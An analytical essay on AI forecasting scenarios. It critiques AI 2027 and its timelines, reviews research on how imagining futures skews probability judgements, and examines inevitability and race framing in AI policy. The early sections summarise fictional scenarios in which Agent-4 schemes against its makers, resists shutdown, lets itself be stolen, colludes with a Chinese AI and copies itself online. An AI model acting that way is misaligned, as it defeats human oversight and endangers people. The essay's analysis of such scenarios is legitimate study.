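| Safety research | The worried researchers keep writing memos that managers ignore | Several dozen outside experts join and help build a weaker system that reasons in plain English |
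| China | The president refuses a pause treaty; the two countries' AI systems later arrange a sham deal | The president also tries to win outright; a later deal gives China's misaligned AI resources in deep space |
| Control at the end | The AI, which kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small group of executives and officials |

The endings have different outcomes, but in each one, the United States and China race to build robots and later make a deal. The main difference is whether the American AI's goals match people's.

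In the good ending, the researchers get their proof because Agent-4's copies contradict each other once they cannot communicate freely. But the ending also needs luck. A few months turn out to be enough to make the next systems safe, and the small group in control happens to use its power mostly well. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on two or three months being enough, but could not think of a realistic one. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Their own plan is the later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction.

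The fork has a weakness as a guide to action. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present before the vote to race, so readers never learn what would win over the two extra members. One more event would have helped, such as a second team repeating the noise experiment the day before the vote.

### Why the authors chose a single story

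Writing a story in full exposes gaps that a general discussion can hide. A writer who has America pause and fix the problem must also work out what China does in the meantime, which is much harder. When the AI 2027 team failed to write a sturdier good ending, they learned how much that ending depended on solving the problem quickly.

Anyone can also check whether a concrete claim turned out wrong. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the export controls came in late 2022, well before the story's date of mid-2024, and that an expected rise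 in AI propaganda did not happen. One good result from one author is encouraging but limited evidence, because people rarely go back to the old forecasts of those who got everything wrong.

The authors also wanted many people to read the scenario. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours, and video versions have had millions of views. Lifland argues that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. These are good reasons to write a scenario, but the number of readers has no bearing on whether the story is accurate.

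### How the dated claims have held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own claims for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It looked at its claims for mid-2026 in an update that August.

| In the story | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | End of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
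| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October 2025 |
| OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3–9 months | Late 2025 | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months |
| China starts to merge its AI projects under state control | Mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it by August |
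| OpenBrain is secure against insiders and top criminal gangs | Mid-2026 | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI meets this standard |

In February the authors estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70–90%. The February figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead raises it to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. In August the authors dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

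AI 2027 got some events wrong as well as their timing, and a single figure for pace measures only how much more slowly the real world is moving. If several American companies are level with one another and China has not merged its projects, different people with different fears would make the October decision.

In February, AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the story. The AI Futures Project had set its starting estimate, for early 2025, before METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. It has since said that the estimate was too high. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one author attributed the low score mostly to this correction, not to slow growth since then.

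Later evidence fits the story better. AI 2027 has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This is close to METR's October assessment that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, although that measures something slightly different. But AI 2027's original model of task length seems to predict growth that is too fast. At the story's pace, AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for public models was 27 hours at a 50% success rate, on a different set of tasks.

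### The model behind the dates

Some critics reject the timing altogether. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calls the predictions "way off" and expects that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Lunt published these counter-predictions so that readers could check them too. METR's October findings already make the prediction about self-improvement look doubtful.

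A more technical objection concerns the curve. The authors' first model extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, and the answer depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. At a steady pace that is 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is:

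4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months

On the second curve, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months. But after three doublings the two curves are only about five weeks apart, so it is hard to tell from early data which one is right, and the result depends mostly on which one the modeller chooses.

The AI Futures Project has conceded much of this. It admitted drawing one published graph wrongly. In December 2025 it replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. In August 2026 it wrote that extrapolating from task length has "huge weaknesses", partly because experts disagree strongly about the curve.

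They also reply that they never relied on the model alone. When the story came out, one version of the model gave December 2028 for an AI that codes better than any person, but Lifland's own median was 2030, meaning he thought such an AI was equally likely to arrive earlier or later than that. The story's date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024. A fault in the model therefore does not refute the date, but the model also adds little support for it.

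### A year in the title

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) presented a revised estimate as a postponed deadline. As late as July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes".

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword saying that they do not know when anyone will build AGI, that 2027 was their most likely single year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Someone could give 2027 an 18% chance and every other year less, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031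 for Lifland. It criticizes newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was.

The complaint is fair, but the authors share the blame. They put the year in the title, wrote in the foreword that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and took more than seven months to add the note. The AI Futures Project denies wanting to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hopes the story does not come true, but a famous date can become one anyway.

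The medians have since moved in both directions. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Faster progress in coding then moved their forecasts earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new medians for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The latest update, in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

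That update also introduced a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The time remaining is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any chance that a government slows it down. Quoting them as plain predictions may make advanced AI seem nearer than the forecasters think it is.

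### What the story settles before the fork

One fork with two endings covers few of the uncertainties in the story. The Centre for Future Generations, by comparison, wrote ten endings across its five scenarios. AI 2027 says that many other branches were explored during its writing and invites other people to publish their own. It includes a second ending partly because a single one might have made the forecast seem more certain than it was.

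A larger problem is that too much has already happened by October 2027, when the story branches. China has stolen a model, one American company is well ahead of the others, and Agent-4 is scheming against its makers. A computer security specialist would learn more from a branch in which the theft fails, and a legislator from one in which inspectors test Agent-4 before the company starts using it.

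AI 2027 defends part of the shared path on the grounds that major government intervention was unlikely before AI could automate research engineering, and that no company was likely to become secure enough soon to keep China out. It calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, and its tabletop exercise starts there. This defence does not cover the six months between April and the vote, when Agent-4 acquires its goals. It also does not help readers who want to prevent the theft, because trying may be worthwhile even if success is unlikely.

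### Changing an assumption

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project story by Steven Veld in the same setting, tests part of the shared path with two main changes. Two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld keeps the dates the same to avoid confusing the comparison.

The close rivals do both harm and good. Under pressure to sell early, one of them releases a system that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress responds by requiring companies to hand over their best models for national security tests. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government can use a rival's AI to examine Agent-4, which was impossible when OpenBrain was far ahead. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders a shutdown because Agent-4 is more likely than not to be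 misaligned. The United States still has another strong system running, so it loses less by stopping than in the original story.

Agent-4's resistance then makes the shutdown much less effective. It has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allied with DeepCent's AI. In November it publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. The president has the will to stop, which was the main thing the committee needed in the original story, but acts after copies have spread.

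Veld also made several smaller changes, including a more competent government and slightly easier safety research, so a reader cannot tell how much of the firmer decision comes from the close rivals and how much from the better government. A writer could separate these effects by changing one assumption at a time and rewriting only the months it affects.

### What to state beside the story

A writer of such a story should put the main assumptions on the first page and separate the likely ones from those chosen only to make the story concrete. In AI 2027, the lack of major government intervention before April 2027 is a likely assumption, while Agent-4's exact goals were chosen to make the story concrete. For each branch point, the writer should say who decides, what they know, what else they could do and what might change their minds. Listing the earlier decisions that could have gone another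 way also helps readers see that the path the branches share isn't fixed.

Confidence needs more than one number. A good note gives the most likely year, each author's median and a wide range, and says whether the figures assume that nobody slows AI down. It should also give the probability of each ending once the story has reached the fork. For AI 2027, part of such a note might have read:

> We wrote this in April 2025 and will next review it in October 2025. We think 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI, but one of us sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and another sees a 50% chance by 2031. We chose 2027 when we started writing in 2024 and have not changed the story's date since.

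At each review, the writer should add new figures with their date and reasons, and leave the old ones visible. If the medians have changed but the story has not, the writer should say so in the note above the first chapter, where people who never read the authors' blog will see it.

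## How imagining a future changes the probability people give it

People who imagine a future event tend to think it more likely afterwards, even when they have learned nothing new. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about elections, sport and fictional people. It is the main reason to worry about how a vivid scenario such as AI 2027 affects its readers' judgement. Some remedies help with one kind of question but make judgements worse on another.

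### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking some students to also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference.

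Carroll attributes the effect to the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true, then look for evidence that fits it and neglect the alternatives. A workshop participant who has to explain how an AI company lost control of its model in 2029 must first assume that the loss of control happened.

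The effect can last. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment in which people who had been asked to explain a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. A deadly flood caused by an earthquake, for example, cannot be more probable than a deadly flood from any cause. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, and called this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

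In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of events in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and gave it an average probability of 2.2%. The other half considered a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and gave it 3.1%. Professionals also made the error of giving a more specific event a higher probability. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a break in relations and a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

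These two results may not show an error. Nobody saw both versions, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the forecasters of a real danger that the other group had overlooked. In that case they gained useful information from the story, and 0.14% was the worse estimate. But people also make the error when they can compare the two statements directly. In October 1980, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final and win the match than just to lose the first set. Hospital doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made the same kind of error 91% of the time.

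A motive is especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman, Mr P., who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, an added cause has this effect when it explains the outcome well, is fairly likely on its own and does not immediately come to mind. Good scenario writers look for such causes. "An AI company skips a safety test because a rival has announced a launch date, and loses control of its model" sounds more likely than "an AI company loses control of its model", although it describes only one way that could happen.

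People are less likely to mistakenly rate a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone if they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the higher figure for the combination. The error became much rarer when the question asked for the number of men. A facilitator can ask for counts too: "Imagine 100 ways the next five years could go. In how many does a company lose control of a model? In how many of those did it skip a test first?"

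### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

A reader who finds each step plausible may well conclude that the whole story is probable. The story's probability also depends heavily on the probability given to each step. A ten-step story has a 35% chance if each step has a 90% chance, but less than 3% if each has a 70% chance. Few people can reliably tell an 80% step from a 90% one, so the exact result deserves little weight.

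The 11% is the probability of this route, and other routes may lead to the same ending. Suppose the story ends with inspectors stopping a dangerous AI system, and someone also stops the system in a third of the cases where events go differently. The chance that the system is stopped is then 0.107 + 0.893 × ⅓, or about 40%. So a critic who multiplies the steps and calls the *ending* improbable is making a mistake too.

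Thinking in stories also leads people to overestimate outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underestimate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, whose success is easier to narrate than its failure. If a plan for inspecting AI companies could fail in twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance, it would have a 64% chance of failing (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though none of those failures would make a convincing scenario on its own. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on a probability, but can be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities.

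### When experts imagine many futures

Imagining several futures instead of one can also distort the probabilities people give them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), summarised by Econlib (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking political experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each path they explored was vivid and plausible (Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, Alberta considers closer ties with the United States), and the experts found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

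The experts also raised their estimates for events that then did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happens to Canada. Canada stayed together, but Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, and a slightly different result might have made the same estimates look accurate.

The experts most affected were open-minded specialists in the topic. Tetlock calls open-minded, self-critical experts "foxes" and those who reason from one big theory "hedgehogs". LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* recounts that foxes forecast consistently better over a twenty-year study. In the scenario exercise, however, hedgehogs did better because they dismissed strange possibilities. Most AI workshops try to recruit well-informed people who are willing to consider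 unfamiliar ideas, and these are the people most likely to overreact to scenarios.

Suppose a participant rates four scenarios for 2035, only one of which can happen, at 40, 35, 30 and 25%. These add up to 130%, so an organiser may be tempted to rescale them to 100% by dividing each by 1.3. The table also shows the ratings the participant might have given before the workshop.

| Main way of governing AI in 2035 | Before | After | After, rescaled |
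|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Voluntary pledges | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| A binding treaty | 15% | 30% | 23% |
| Emergency military control | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

Here the workshop participants discussed the treaty and military control at length, and raised the probability of each by 15 points. Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100% again but doesn't remove the bias. Military control still has almost twice its original probability, and the two scenarios that nobody discussed have lost a combined 17 points. Rescaling would recover the original figures only if imagining the scenarios had inflated all four probabilities in the same proportion.

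It also assumes that the four scenarios cover everything. If the participant thinks there is a 15% chance of something else, the four should sum to 85%, which gives about 26, 23, 20 and 16%. A safer method is to divide 100% from the top down. The facilitator first asks for the chance that governments rely on ordinary national measures (laws or pledges), then for the chance of a treaty or military control, then for the chance of anything else, and makes sure the three figures add up to 100%. The participant then splits each figure further. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a programme that trained forecasters for less than an hour a year, and whose lessons on scenarios included the rule that all options must add up to 100%.

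### Explaining a second outcome

Imagining alternatives worked very well in another kind of experiment. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including their answers to a test of their willingness to take risks. The researchers had balanced the answers to show no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities, and a control group did mathematics problems. All the students then rated the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

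The control group's average rating was 8.2, compared with 10.1 for students who had explained only a positive link and 5.9 for those who had explained only a negative one. Students who had explained two possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, which was not statistically different from the control group. This held even when the second possibility was not the opposite of the first. The students did not simply take the midpoint between the two, since those who had explained "positive" and "none" gave much the same ratings as those who had explained "negative" and "none". In their written reasons, they mentioned possibilities they had not been asked to explain as often as those they had. Explaining a second outcome seems to have led them to think about others.

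The remedy only brought students back to the control group's belief in a modest positive link, which the evidence did not show. Someone who arrives at a workshop convinced that AI will end badly may still be convinced after explaining three good outcomes. In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman also found that the effect of an alternative depended on how plausible people thought it was, so a good ending that readers find implausible will probably do little to offset a convincing catastrophe.

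The most likely reason that alternatives helped the students but misled Tetlock's experts is that the two groups gave their answers differently. The students placed one mark on one scale, so moving towards one possibility meant moving away from another. Tetlock's experts could raise every probability at once. A workshop that asks for a separate rating of each scenario is closer to Tetlock's exercise, so it needs the check on the total.

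Explaining several possibilities has another drawback when people aren't given a list of answers. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, asked people why employees at a fast-food chain kept stealing. Those who wrote more than one explanation became more willing to wait and look for information, but there were also signs that having several good explanations made people feel they needed no more data. An organiser can counter this by ending the session with a list of facts to find out.

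### Showing the best and worst cases together

Many scenario sets pair a best case with a worst case, partly to help readers grasp how uncertain the future is. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested such pairs with 68 business students, who forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of past demand. The researchers had generated the demand figures as random variation around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. The average error was 16.9 units for students who saw only the graphs, 24.3 for those who also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario, and 23.4 for those who also read a strongly optimistic and a strongly pessimistic one.

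The scenarios did not cure overconfidence either, as students in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied. The researchers attribute the larger errors to students believing whichever scenario matched the latest week's figure and discounting the other. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, so students treated a random rise as a trend. Someone who reads a hopeful and a frightening AI scenario in a week of alarming news could make the same mistake. Unlike random changes in demand, however, news about AI sometimes should change a forecast.

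A second study by some of the same researchers, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), had people forecast product demand or a stock market index *on the assumption* that a given scenario came true. Seeing the opposite scenario as well made the forecasts more extreme, though it should have made no difference because each scenario describes a separate world. The worst case looked worse beside a best case, and people also became more confident in their forecasts.

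Participants should see a bad future alone when estimating how many jobs would disappear in it, but they need to see the alternatives when estimating how likely it is. The organiser can therefore hand out one scenario at a time, collect estimates of its consequences, and ask for probabilities only after everyone has read the whole set.

Some critics also object to pairs because one good and one bad ending suggest even odds. A reader of AI 2027, which has one of each, might conclude that the chance of survival is about 50%. Hirt and Markman's students did not settle in the middle, and Goodwin's students leaned towards one scenario. But neither experiment asked for the probabilities of two endings, so the objection remains a reasonable worry that they did not test directly. Adding endings does not solve the problem, since one good ending and three bad ones could suggest three-to-one odds of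 a bad outcome. The number of endings reflects what the writer found worth exploring, and the writer should say so next to them.

### An experiment with an AI crisis

One researcher ran a small experiment on AI with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them first imagined being president of the United States at a time when China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to hand it control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% said they would authorise the strike. All 42 participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation within 100 years.

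| Form of cooperation | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among those who had read the story, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. If the story had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With so few people, this is weak evidence. If individual answers typically varied by 25 points, which is plausible for such questions, the margin of error on each difference would be about 15 points either way, larger than any difference in the table.

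The experiment did not ask how likely a war was, so the story may have raised people's estimates for anything dramatic between the two countries, much as every outcome rose for Tetlock's experts. The control group read no story, so the crisis in the story may not have caused the increase. A higher estimate also does not mean stronger support for cooperation. A better version would give the control group a calm story about the same two countries, add questions about conflict, and recruit several hundred people from outside the forum.

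### Whether to attach probabilities

Scenario planners have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios since the 1970s, when General Electric's team did so and Shell's did not. One argument against doing so is that advanced AI will arrive only once, so there is no record of similar cases to count. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that the probability one gives it depends on which other events one compares it with. Mellers and colleagues also show how to make forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate, which would be impossible if those probabilities were meaningless.

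Forecasting accurately is harder over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage even at shorter range. They also found that experts lost their advantage when a question assumed a nuclear war before 2022. This is discouraging for AI scenarios, many of which assume a similarly large break with the past.

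Giving scenarios probabilities may also lead readers to plan for the one rated most likely and ignore the rest. Planners who only want to know whether a plan works in every scenario don't need probabilities.

The best argument for stating probabilities is that readers will form estimates anyway. Without a stated figure, they are likely to go by how vivid the story was, and nobody can check or correct an unwritten estimate. Some decisions also depend on a probability, although often only roughly. Suppose an AI inspectorate could buy a £5 million backup computing centre that would prevent £100 million of damage in one scenario and be useless in the others. The centre is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5% chance, so the inspectorate has to decide whether the scenario is a remote possibility or a serious one, but it doesn't have to choose between 15% and 30%.

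Probabilities are more useful when they refer to broad outcomes. A ten-page story will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so a figure of 20% beside it must refer to something wider, such as any future in which a company loses control of a model. The writer should specify that outcome. Organisers should collect participants' estimates before anyone reads the scenarios and again at the end. If someone has gone from 10% to 25%, the facilitator can ask what changed their mind. They may have good reason to keep the new figure if they name a fact or a cause they had not considered, but if they can only retell the story, they should probably go back to 10%.

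## Wording that makes an AI outcome seem fixed or open to choice

Two writers can give an outcome the same probability and still leave readers with very different ideas of what anyone can do about it. "Congress won't pass an AI law this year" and "Congress has until August to pass the AI bill, and will probably run out of time" could both come from someone who gives the bill a 20% chance. The second is more useful to a campaigner because it gives the deadline and the likely reason for failure.

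Claims that AI outcomes are inevitable are common in policy debates, and some legislators have based arguments on them. Researchers know much less about how these claims affect audiences. Most experiments on AI messages have measured fear, blame or support for a policy, not how much control people feel they have.

### Inevitability in the Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 21 witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted their statements and the senators' replies into three main themes, one of which was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used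 the same image at an earlier hearing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted two courses for his company: giving people time to get used to the technology, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that OpenAI would build the technology in both cases.

Dally's claim was true of published software, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But it did not follow that governments had no way to limit systems that nobody had built yet. Companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the largest new models, and chips can't be sent electronically. The US government was already restricting their export to China when Dally spoke.

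Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush without rules. His forecast was correct, but he was also one of the hundred people who could have voted for a pause. If every senator who wants a pause reasons this way, nobody proposes one, and the forecast comes true partly because they believed it. A legislator can avoid this by stating their own position and their forecast separately, for example "I would vote for a pause" and "I expect about thirty colleagues to join me".

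Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to expect no legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. This goes too far, because Blumenthal had dismissed one policy while working on another. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing advanced AI should need a licence from an independent body. Leach gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often witnesses used or disputed it, so the study shows that such claims came up in the hearings, but not that they changed a vote.

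Leach notes that the same industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that AI will advance somewhere in the world whatever Congress does, but that America could easily lose its lead. That argument depends on what other countries would do, and witnesses should have to defend their claims about those countries openly.

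### Race language

People usually describe those other countries as rivals in a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an actual AI race and talk of one could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Race language leaves open who will win, but it makes slowing down look pointless because someone else will finish first. *Against the new space race* adds that comparing AI with the space race makes AI look like a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, and pressures governments to regulate less.

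Companies have used the language of an AI race with China to try to influence policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments to the Trump administration on a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

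Transformer also argues that the race is partly imaginary. China's most comprehensive AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across industries. The strategy is useful evidence of China's priorities, but governments do not publish all their plans, and China's latest five-year plan does include exploring routes to general AI. The article is not an independent check on the 2018 warning, since its author drew on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

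Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it real. Suppose two governments would each accept a six-month limit on training new models if they thought the other was at least 60% likely to keep to it. If each puts that chance at 70%, both accept. If a year of speeches about the race lowers both estimates to 50%, both refuse, and each takes the other's refusal as proof that the speeches were right. Transformer reports a small sign of this from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a similar argument in a Cambridge University essay collection, that the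 arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

A scenario writer should still include competition where it exists, or the cooperative ending will not be credible. It helps to say how far behind a rival is. If readers know the gap is two months, they can discuss which safety tests would fit into that time.

### Claims with an "unless"

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-like texts from three sides of the AI debate and finds that all three treat the future as predetermined unless people adopt their preferred remedy. To represent people worried about extinction, the paper uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects catastrophe unless governments cooperate to halt or strictly control the development of superintelligence. For accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible,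 it uses the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects prosperity as long as governments leave markets alone. For critics who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance, it uses the Distributed AI Research Institute, which expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

None of the three texts strictly claims that the outcome is inevitable, because the word "unless" allows that people could change it. But on this reading, each text offers only one way to avoid the outcome. A reader who thinks that way is unworkable, such as a diplomat who considers a global agreement hopeless, may come away as fatalistic as if the text had no "unless".

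One text cannot represent a whole movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev do not try to show how these ideas reach policymakers. They do cite broader evidence from Bareis and Katzenbach, who found in 2022 that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

The same distinction applies to the best-known warning about AI, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. The title is a conditional claim, though it is easy to hear as a prophecy. "It" is superintelligence (AI that is better than people at essentially every mental task) built with methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

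Suppose a reader gives a 95% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence, and a 90% chance that someone does. Leaving other dangers aside, the overall chance of extinction is:

0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

If a treaty reduced the chance of anyone building the system to 40%, the chance of extinction would fall to 38%. This reader is very pessimistic but has a strong sense of control, though only over decisions made before the system exists.

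The title leaves much less room for decisions made afterwards. To a safety team at an AI company, "everyone dies" is close to a claim that the outcome is inevitable, because it implies that their tests and safeguards will not save anyone. People who expect those methods to work reject the conditional claim, however likely they think a treaty is.

Fatalism can also come from combining two claims that different people make. The first is that someone is bound to build superintelligence, as talk of the genie being out of the bottle suggests, and the second is that everyone dies if they do. Together they imply that extinction is certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first claim, and most people who make it reject the second. A facilitator who hears a participant combine them can ask for a separate probability for each, since few people are equally sure of both.

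### What the message experiments measured

An Oxford master's student tested messages of fear and hope on 1,200 Americans. One group read an article about catastrophic risks from AI, another read a version that emphasised promising work to reduce them, a third read a mixture that moved from fear to hope, and a control group read none of these. The fearful article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

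The results were different for a new federal regulator. All three articles raised support for it, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The hopeful article had the highest average, which the student attributed partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. That confidence is related to perceived control, but it concerned only one policy. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the student wrote all the articles, used only one for each emotion and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and because readers found the fearful article less credible.

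*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about extinction will not build a movement for AI regulation. This is consistent with the Oxford results, because someone can give the risk the highest rating in a survey and then do nothing about it.

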